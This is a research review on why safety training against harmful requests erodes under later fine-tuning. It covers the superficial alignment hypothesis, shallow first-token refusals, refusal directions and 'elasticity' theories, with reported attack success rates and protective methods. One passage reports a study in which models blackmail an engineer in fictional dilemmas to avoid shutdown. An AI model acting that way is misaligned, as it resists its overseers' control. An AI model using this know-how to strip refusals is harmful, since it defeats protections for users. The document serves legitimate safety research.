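No published experiment appears to have compared how quickly a model recovers refusals and an ordinary skill that it had learned equally well and lost to the same degree. Guo and colleagues retrained only the safety behavior, as did Ung and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues come closest because they report both kinds of recovery, but under very different conditions. Their safety test used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which lost its refusals after training on ten examples that taught it to act as an "absolutely obedient agent" and regained them after training on ten refusals. Their test of ordinary knowledge used a much smaller model and retrained it on questions about tens of thousands of people, so it doesn't show how few would have been enough.

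The models that Guo and colleagues trained could be used to test directly whether safety returns faster than other skills. After the 5,000-example run, researchers could train one copy of Llama on 50 refusals and another on 50 exam questions, with the same number of updates, and then test both on new questions. A third copy, trained on 50 examples of an unfamiliar skill, would show how much of each recovery was new learning.

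## What does the superficial alignment hypothesis say?

In some models, ten examples are enough to restore lost refusals, which suggests that safety training adds little to what a model already has. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the broader claim that a language model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mostly selects how the model uses it. If that is right, safety training may add only a thin layer to the model. Concluding that further training will easily damage this layer requires another premise.

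### One thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *LIMA*. They wrote that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They use "alignment" to mean all training after pretraining, not only safety training. They reasoned that if this training mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough.

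"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without any preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They tended to prefer it to the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples, and in 43% of cases they rated its responses as good as or better than those of GPT-4, the leading model at the time. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as much data from a single source did not improve response quality.

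LIMA's 1,000 training examples made it a good assistant but did not teach it to refuse reliably. Only 13 of them showed how to reject a request, fully or in part. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. For instance, it gave advice on sedatives to a user who planned to drug a neighbor's dog. The researchers give no score for a version without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

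### Thirteen numbers

Another argument for the hypothesis is that a model needs very little adjustment to perform much better. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total.

The 91% depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training favors those with the correct final answer. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes the model absorb many irrelevant details from the written solutions, whereas a reward carries only the relevant information, which is whether the answer was right.

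This experiment is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks, because the model had already been through instruction training. The method also combines the 13 trained numbers with fixed random matrices to change weights throughout the model, so a change that takes few numbers to describe can still affect much of the network. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* avoids the problem of prior instruction training by starting from pretrained models. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

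### A prompt and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the weights alone. They put a general description of a helpful and responsible assistant in front of each request, followed by three sample exchanges. The whole prompt was 1,011 tokens long. OpenAI models then graded the responses from 1 to 5, with these results for Llama-2-7B:

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety |
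|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with a bare template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Pretrained, with the prompt and three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Pretrained, with the prompt and eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned model | 4.10 | 5.00 |

With eight examples, the pretrained model almost matched the aligned one on safety. For the larger Llama-2-70B, the description and just one example, about renewable energy, raised the safety score from 1.50 to 4.88, so the model must already have been able to tell many harmful requests from harmless ones.

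Lin and colleagues also looked for places where training had changed the model's choice of words. At each position in responses from the aligned Llama-2-7B, they gave the pretrained model the same preceding text. Both models ranked the same token first in 77.7% of positions. The differences were mostly in style and in words used for refusing, such as "cannot" and "sorry", and were largest near the start of a response. But this comparison understates the effect of training, because the pretrained model was continuing text that the aligned model had begun. On its own, it might have written something quite different.

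### What counts as knowledge

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object to the hypothesis on the grounds that chat quality is mostly style. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising with the number of examples *D*, roughly in proportion to *D*^(1/*b*), where *b* depends on the model and task. If *b* were 4, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples.

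They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 math examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the math version solved 46.5%. GPT-4o still rated the LIMA version's responses better in 84.4% of comparisons, apparently because they read more like a chatbot's. Much of the original evidence for the hypothesis came from judgments of this kind.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also showed that training after pretraining can help a model use new facts. They first trained one version of Llama-3-8B to answer questions in several steps, using only older information. They then trained both this version and the pretrained model on 100 recent news events. On questions that required combining a news event with another fact, the version with the earlier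 training scored 55% and the pretrained model scored 37%.

The two sides mean different things by knowledge. For Zhou and colleagues, a model has knowledge if a little training can bring it out. Their critics think a model that already had an ability would reach its best score quickly, so they take steady improvement as evidence of new learning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower test, which counts as superficial only what a model gains from changes to its output layer and so does not count reasoning.

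Performance before training can't show whether a model already has an ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that an ability a model has but does not show gives the same score as one it lacks. They propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs in training. The measure starts with the number of bits needed to encode the training answers one at a time, using the model's predictions as it learns. It then subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. If 100 training answers take 150 bits and the finished model needs half a bit for each new answer, the model has absorbed 150 − 50 = 100 bits. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and reports that, when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often bring out much of it.

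Either side of this dispute could be right about refusal. The wording of a refusal is a matter of style, but deciding which requests are harmful can take judgment that keeps improving with more examples.

### The shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word "knowledge" with a length. They define a task *T* as a range of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score *δ* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

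*C*(*T*, *δ*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ *δ* }

Conditional complexity, *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*), is the same quantity when the program is allowed to use a model's weights *θ* without counting them toward its length. A program that solves school math problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would need code for interpreting English and planning a solution. A program that can use a pretrained model may need only a few lines of code and a prompt.

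The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. Under the hypothesis, many useful tasks with high complexity have low conditional complexity given a pretrained model, even at a high target score.

On this definition, the three kinds of support are three ways to write a short program, which can contain a few training examples, a small set of weight changes or a prompt. The definition also partly answers the critics. A higher target may need a longer program, so scores can keep rising with more data even if a short program is enough to reach a somewhat lower score. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no maximum length for a "short" program and no minimum for a "high" score, so no single result could refute their version of the hypothesis. They measure the trade-off between length and score instead.

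### Measuring a program's length

Suppose the task is to refuse harmful requests, with a target of 90%. One program puts a 30-token instruction in front of every request to a pretrained model. The script that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use to run such a prompt takes 3,704 bits. They treat the Python language and its libraries as part of the machine, so these don't count toward the script's size.

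The program can use the model to compress the instruction. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the token takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so more predictable tokens take fewer bits. If every token has a probability of 1/8, each takes 3 bits and the 30-token instruction takes 90 bits. The whole program is then 3,794 bits long, or about 474 bytes.

A second program stores changes to the weights. The smallest LoRA change to one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix consists of 8,192 numbers, which take 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. The script adds 8,376 bits, for a total of 139,448 bits, or about 17 kilobytes. A third program stores a fully fine-tuned copy of a model with 7 billion parameters and takes about 14 gigabytes.

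If all three reach the target, the conditional complexity is at most 3,794 bits. All the measured complexities are upper limits because someone might find a shorter program, and no general method can find the shortest one.

### What pretraining and post-training contribute

Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated the complexity of school math, English-to-French translation and following formatting instructions, but not of refusal. They used three open pretrained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Before adaptation, the models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the GSM8K math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs brought no substantial further gain.

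In general, the best short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used compressed training examples, and the best long ones used stored weight changes.

The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. The best program they found for a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of the math problems. The best program for the pretrained model solved 67.6%, so pretraining had made a much higher score possible, but that program was about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) long. After post-training (all the training after pretraining), programs longer than about 10,000 bits gave almost no further improvement, so a much shorter program was enough for a high score.

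However, post-training also raised the best math score of the smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, from 58.4% to 82.8%, which supports the critics' view that post-training can add ability. The post-training data of both models included material based on the GSM8K training set, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Why short does not mean fragile

Task complexity is the length of the shortest program for a behavior, regardless of how the model acquired it. In the refusal example, the prompt, the small weight change and the fully fine-tuned copy could all produce refusals equally often. The complexity would be the same for all three, but further training might affect them very differently.

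Even two programs of the same kind and length can differ in how easily fine-tuning can break them. Suppose a program produces refusals by adding a fixed amount to the refusal's logit whenever a request is harmful. The numbers 4 and 16 each take 16 bits to store, but adding 16 gives refusals a wider margin, which can survive fine-tuning that would eliminate the margin from adding 4.

If refusals depend on only a few directions among billions of weights, we might expect most training to miss them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* includes a calculation for an update in a random direction. If *d* directions matter for safety in a model with *n* weights, about *d*/*n* of the update's squared length falls in those directions. For 100 directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in 70 million. The expected damage depends on the total sensitivity across all directions, so concentrating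 that sensitivity in fewer directions does not increase the expected damage.

Real fine-tuning is not random, and the paper argues that it can turn toward these directions even when it starts out away from them. Its measurements on two small models suggest that safe responses depend on relatively few directions, but that doesn't mean the model is unusually sensitive along them. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made refusals less sensitive to small weight changes, and that sensitivity rose sharply only after benign fine-tuning.

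Low complexity is better evidence of how easily someone can restore refusals than of how easily a model loses them. If ten examples restore them, then a short program can turn the damaged model into one that refuses. There may also be a short program that removes refusals from an aligned model. But someone fine-tuning a model on patient records is not looking for that program, and their training will not necessarily find it just because it exists.

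To conclude that refusals are fragile because they have a short description, we must also assume that the new training changes the model in the particular directions refusals depend on, and by more than their margin can absorb. Both the safety version of the hypothesis and the argument that further training pulls a model back toward its pretrained state need this kind of assumption. For safety erosion to differ from ordinary forgetting, the new training must also damage refusals more than other skills with equally short descriptions. School math is one of those skills, since Olmo3-32B needed a program of only 545 bytes to solve most of the problems.

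## Is safety training too thin to last?

Many researchers explain the loss of refusals by calling safety training shallow. Some mean that it changes only the first few words of a response. Others mean that it depends on a small share of the model's neurons, or on a few directions in its internal activity. Safety training could be shallow in one of these ways but not the others, and shallow training could still last. If shallowness causes the loss, deeper safety training should survive more fine-tuning.

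### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its responses to the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers gave the same requests to the pretrained Llama-2-7B but started each response for it with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In ordinary text, a refusal that has begun usually continues as one, so safety training can make a model look very safe just by making such openings likely.

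To find out whether real safety training does this, they took harmful answers to the same requests and went through them one token at a time. At each position, the aligned model and the pretrained model received the request and the answer so far, and each assigned a probability to every possible next token. The researchers compared the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ:

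KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the aligned model's probability for a token, *q* is the pretrained model's, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose only two openings are possible, and one is a refusal. If the aligned model gives the refusal 98% and the pretrained model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.16. If later in the answer the aligned model gives one of two continuations 90% and the pretrained model gives it 92%, the divergence is about 0.003. In both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

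Training of this kind barely changes how likely the model is to continue a harmful answer after the opening. If it lowers the chance of a harmful opening from 90% to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the whole answer becomes 900 times less likely, but the model is as likely as before to finish the answer once it has begun. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time when its response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first 40.

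Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In preference training, the model is scored on its own responses, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, it gets almost no training in stopping a harmful answer after starting one.

But the depth can vary with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimization with a version that presents the examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. A model's internal recognition of harm can also persist when its reluctance to continue fades. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this recognition gets stronger as a harmful response goes on, although it is clearly readable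 only at special tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

### Few neurons and few directions

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looks for the neurons responsible for safety by comparing models before and after preference training. Copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons from the later version into the earlier one reproduced over 90% of the gain in safety. These neurons were 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model. Copying random sets of the same size worked significantly less well.

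Li and Kim proposed a safety version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, summarize it as the claim that safety training is an implicit yes-or-no classification that needs only a small fraction of neurons. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same hypothesis in terms of small turns in the model's decision directions. In both descriptions, safety training adds a simple decision to abilities the model already has.

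*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in each chat model tested depended on activity along one internal direction. Removing that activity made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and increasing it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later work has found that refusal is less simple than the 2024 result suggested. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study found families of directions that can each control refusal, and another study separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals made because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. But strengthening any of these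 directions increased refusals of every kind in much the same way, because the different kinds share a core of internal features. A single change could therefore still weaken many kinds of refusal at once.

If recognition of harm and refusal are separate, fine-tuning could break the link between them and leave the recognition in place. Guo and colleagues argue that it does, partly from an experiment with Llama. They copied the final layer's activity from an aligned model into its fine-tuned version, at the position where the response begins, and this restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. But the model computes its first word almost directly from that activity, so copying it should restore nearly all of the margin wherever in the model the damage is. They also found that some refusal signal still builds up through the layers after fine-tuning, which is better evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak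 and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats all such accounts as hypotheses about particular models.

### Protecting the thin part

Protecting the neurons that matter most for safety mostly fails to preserve it during fine-tuning. It should work if fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the few places that hold them. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei and colleagues identified these neurons and froze them while fine-tuning the model on harmless Alpaca examples. Freezing prevented the loss of safety only when they used just ten examples and froze more than half of the neurons. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites another study in which freezing safety-related weights was not enough.

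Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the frozen neurons. It may also change the inputs to those neurons, which would change their outputs even though their weights are frozen. In either case, fine-tuning can remove a behavior that depends on few neurons without overwriting them.

Protecting the first tokens worked much better. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning procedure so that the push toward each training token weakens as the model's probability for that token rises above its value in the aligned model. If the probability has grown by a factor of *r*, the push is multiplied by

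2 / (1 + *r*^*β*)

where *β* sets how strict the limit is. They used a *β* of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, the push falls to 48% of its normal strength at the first position, 2% at the next four, and only 89% later in the response.

Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the limit, ASR rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good, scoring 50.1 on word overlap compared with 51.7 without it. After fine-tuning on writing database queries, ASR was 15.4% without the limit and 3.2% with it. Fine-tuning on math problems did little damage to safety even without the limit, which lowered accuracy by about four points.

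These results suggest that much of the loss in Llama does come from changes to the opening tokens, but they don't show that a model with shallow safety training must lose its refusals. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's ASR went from 1.8% to at most 2.9% after fine-tuning on the same tasks without any protection. Yet Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens, and the model opened 96.7% of its responses to harmful requests with "I am unable". Something other than token depth must explain why Gemma's refusals were so much more durable than Llama's.

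### Refusing in the middle of an answer

Qi and colleagues also made the safety training deeper. They wrote 256 examples in which a response begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Half of the time, training used only the refusal. Otherwise, the harmful opening was between 1 and 100 tokens long. To preserve the model's ordinary behavior, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier responses.

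The training deepened the model's safety, as intended. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the new version of Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully only 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% before. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The researchers report that it also lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on benign data, although fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

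This is the most direct evidence that deeper safety training lasts longer, but the new version was also trained on 256 more safety examples than the original. Half of its safety training consisted of ordinary refusals, which may have widened the margin at the first token. A fair comparison would use a model trained on the same examples without the harmful openings.

Deeper training could also help in more than one way. It might slow the erosion of the refusal at the first token. Alternatively, fine-tuning might erode that refusal just as quickly as before, but the model might recover a few words into a harmful answer because it has learned to stop there. The model would then score as safer even though its first-token refusal was no more durable. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need to track the first-token margin during fine-tuning along with ASR.

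### 256 examples against 10,000

Another way to thicken safety training is to use more of it. The versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 that Guo and colleagues trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples allow a comparison. Both versions started with an ASR of 0%, slightly below the released models. The table gives ASR after benign fine-tuning, in percent:

| Fine-tuning | As released | 256 extra | 10,000 extra |
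|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama, 100 Dolly examples | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 71.2 | 74.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama, 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA | 2.4 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen, 100 Alpaca examples | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen, 100 Dolly examples | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 57.9 | 69.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen, 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

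Outside the LoRA runs, the version with 10,000 examples always did better than the version with 256, by between 5 and 26 points. But the released models, which had no extra safety training, also did better than the 256-example versions every time, so the gap isn't clear evidence that thickness helps. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the released Qwen did better than both of its retrained versions. The smaller gaps may also be noise. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the three versions of Llama on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples for another comparison, the results differed from those in the table by up to four points.

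With LoRA, which changes the model less, the Llama results fit the thickness account less well. The released version kept nearly all its refusals, while both retrained versions lost some of theirs.

A small amount of extra safety training may partly replace a model's existing refusals with new, less firmly learned ones, though Guo and colleagues did not test this. The larger set paired harmful requests with explicit refusals from GPT-4o. Training on thousands of these pairs gives the model more practice at refusing, but there is no particular reason to expect it to spread safety over later tokens or more directions. The experiment therefore mainly tests the amount of safety training, which doesn't reliably predict how long safety lasts.

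Safety training can evidently cause forgetting too. Before any benign fine-tuning, the larger dose had already lowered Llama's score on the MMLU exam questions from 68.6% to 63.1% and its score on school science from 82.2% to 72.5%.

### Starting in pretraining

Safety training would be thickest if it ran through all of a model's training. In June 2026, Li and colleagues tried this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. After every passage of up to about 100 words, they inserted a safety classifier's label, "safe" or "unsafe", with a category for unsafe text. Later training used the same format for responses. The finished model labels its own output as it writes and stops after an "unsafe" label.

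The model that began learning to give verdicts during pretraining caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned only after pretraining. It was also much more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, which quickly erased the other model's habit of giving verdicts. But both models stayed safe after benign fine-tuning on math problems, so the early start made no clear difference in the case most relevant to ordinary forgetting.

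Both models had two aids in these tests. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original training examples into the new data, a small amount of replay, and changed the conversation format so that each response began with the marker that opens a verdict. When they removed both aids from the model that started in pretraining, its ASR rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Even behavior trained over 100 billion tokens therefore did not reliably survive fine-tuning without help. Because one of the aids supplied the first token of the desired behavior, the model still depended on how a response begins, despite its early start.

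Developers could instead try to give the model fewer harmful abilities for safety training to suppress. Li and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, with a model of 135 million parameters. The harmful requests asked which drug would cause a given injury. When they removed every direct answer from the pretraining text, the model could still work backward from statements about side effects, and after benign fine-tuning it answered 43.2% of the harmful requests. Removing all mention of injuries reduced this nearly to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. When they removed only the direct answers and added the verdicts, the model answered 2.2% of the harmful requests, and its accuracy on legitimate questions was 75.0%. The artificial world is so small and regular that these numbers are weak evidence about real models, but the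 experiment shows how a harmful ability can survive safety training even when nobody taught it directly.

### Teaching the reasons

Safety training can also be thin in its content, if it teaches a model what to do in certain situations but not why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often a model acting on its own in fictional dilemmas did something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, rather than how often it refused requests.

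Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical problem worked as well with 3 million tokens as the dilemmas did with 85 million. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a separate, broader assessment of misbehavior. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from teaching reasons to models with about 4 billion parameters.

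The gains did survive some further training. The team prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, some of them trained on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and then put all four through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout. However, the reinforcement learning was also designed to make the models less harmful. The experiment therefore shows that later safety training doesn't wipe out the benefit of earlier safety training, but it didn't test the effect of months of unrelated training on code, or of a customer's fine-tuning.

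It is also uncertain how broadly these gains apply. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A behavior learned in only a few contexts may still be hard to erase there. But if fine-tuning changes the style or setting of a model's responses enough to take it outside those contexts, the effect of narrow training could be mistaken for forgetting.

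### How to test whether thinness is the cause

A controlled experiment on token depth would train two copies of one model with equal numbers of examples and updates. One would learn plain refusals, and the other would learn the same refusals after harmful openings of various lengths. The researchers would check that both copies had the same attack success rate, over-refusal and margin at the first token, then fine-tune both on the same harmless data. If the deeper copy kept its refusals longer, and copies of intermediate depth fell in between, depth would be helping to preserve them. If the difference vanished once the margins matched, shallow training would be fragile only because it usually leaves a small margin.

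The same experiment needs a harmless behavior that is just as thin as refusal. For example, researchers could teach a model to answer cooking questions in French. This behavior also depends heavily on the first few words, since a response that begins in French will probably continue in French. The researchers would use the token-by-token comparison to confirm that the training was equally shallow, match the margins, and fine-tune the model on English text about other subjects. If the French answers disappeared as quickly as refusals do, thinness could explain why safety training is lost so fast, and the loss would still be ordinary forgetting of a kind that affects any thin behavior.

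## Does further training pull a model back toward its pretrained state?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training moves an aligned model back toward the behavior it had after pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. In ordinary forgetting, new training overwrites the weights it needs and changes the old behavior in no particular direction. If this claim is right, a fine-tuned model stops refusing because it is returning to a state in which it seldom refused, and the content of the new data matters much less than it would in ordinary forgetting.

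### A model as a compressor

Ji and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text. They treat a model's whole training history as one compression problem, in which a single code has to encode the pretraining data, the alignment data and any later fine-tuning data.

They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, with a probability on each branch. A model of limited size can learn the tree only to a certain depth. When a model is trained on several datasets, the probability it learns for a branch is the average of the datasets' probabilities for that branch, weighted by dataset size.

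Ji and colleagues prove a theorem about adding a small third dataset to the pretraining and alignment sets. As the new dataset grows, the compression of the alignment set changes *k* times as fast as that of the pretraining set, up to a constant factor, where *k* is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. The change for each dataset is therefore inversely proportional to its size. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiff spring (pretraining) barely stretches and the weak one (alignment) stretches a lot.

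### A worked case

Suppose the pretraining data contain one million responses to a certain kind of harmful request, and 10% of them are refusals. The alignment set has 1,000 responses, all refusals, so *k* is 1,000. A model fitted to both sets refuses 101,000 times in 1,001,000, or 10.090% of the time. Adding 100 new responses, none of them refusals, lowers the rate to 10.089%. Each alignment example then takes 0.000144 more bits to store, and each pretraining example takes 0.000000144 fewer on average. The first change is 1,000 times the size of the second, as the theorem requires.

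The ratio arises because a model fitted to all its data already encodes that data in the shortest total length, so a very small change to the model leaves the total almost the same. If the change shortens the code for the pretraining set, it must lengthen the code for the alignment set by about the same amount. The alignment set has only a thousandth as many examples, so the change per example is about a thousand times larger.

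But which dataset loses depends on what the new responses contain, not on size. If the 100 new responses had been refusals, the alignment set would have gained and the pretraining set would have lost. In the published theorem, both sets change in the same direction, which can't happen here when the new dataset is very small. The proof drops a term as large as its result. The paper also describes a lower score as better compression, although by its own definition a higher score is better.

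More importantly, the model in this example refused only 10% of the time to begin with, because the alignment set is too small to have much effect in a joint fit. Real aligned models refuse most harmful requests because their safety training came last, and the theorem ignores the order of training. It also assumes that the pretraining data is still in the training set. During fine-tuning, only the new examples produce gradients, so pretraining can influence the result only through its effect on the weights.

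Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof assumes a particular distribution of probabilities across the tree, which they say needs empirical study, and that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

### Resistance and rebound

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In the first, Ji and colleagues tested for resistance, the idea that a model moves back toward its earlier state more easily than it moves away. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones. Training on the earlier checkpoint's responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. With Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.167 when they trained the third checkpoint on the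 first one's responses and 0.235 in the other direction.

Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, and earlier checkpoints may write more predictable text. None of the checkpoints was the pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show a pull toward the pretrained state.

The second experiment tested rebound, the idea that more heavily aligned models move back toward their pretrained state faster. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then leveled off. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative movie reviews, so rebound is not specific to safety.

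The surprising result that more safety training leaves a model less safe does not seem to carry over to benign fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on harmless data, the versions trained on 10,000 extra safety examples always kept more of their refusals than the versions trained on 256. In the rebound experiment, the new data directly contradicted the old data, which would change the model's behavior with or without a pull from pretraining.

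Ji and colleagues also found that rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama comparison is the closest to a test of the theory because it varies the amount of pretraining while keeping the model's design fixed. However, longer pretraining might make a model quicker to learn anything, including unsafe responses. Ruling this out would require checking how quickly the same models learn something unrelated to their earlier training.

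### The rebound force

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* replaces the compression argument with a calculation of what one training step does. In the simplest version, a response is a single token, and training on one token does not affect the scores of others except through the model's current probabilities. Let *s* be the probability of a safe response. Among safe responses, token *i* has probability *a*ᵢ. Among unsafe ones, it has probability *b*ᵢ. In the new data, it has probability *p*ᵢ. With learning rate *η*, one step changes *s* by about

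Δ*s* = *η* *s*(1 − *s*) [ Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ − *s* Σ*a*ᵢ² + (1 − *s*) Σ*b*ᵢ² ]

The first sum in the brackets is the driving force. It is positive when the new data resemble the model's safe responses more than its unsafe ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which doesn't depend on the new data. It arises because fine-tuning raises the scores of tokens in the data while lowering every token's score in proportion to its current probability, which lowers the model's most probable responses the most.

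The sum Σ*a*ᵢ² measures how narrow the safe responses are. It is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely. Suppose 90% of the model's responses are safe and its unsafe responses are spread evenly over 100 openings, so Σ*b*ᵢ² is 0.01. With a single refusal opening, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = −0.899. With ten equally likely openings, it is −0.089. In this example, narrow safety training that repeats one stock refusal makes the force about ten times stronger than training with ten different openings.

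The researchers tested this prediction with four sets of refusals to the same requests: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, refusals written by another model, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then fine-tuned them on harmful answers or on harmless Alpaca examples. At the same level of safety, models trained on narrower sets lost that safety faster. The Alpaca result matters most because data unrelated to safety should produce little driving force. But refusals written by a model may contain explanations that the stock sentences lack, so variety may not be the only cause. The researchers could not measure the forces in models this large, and they present the results only as consistent with the formula.

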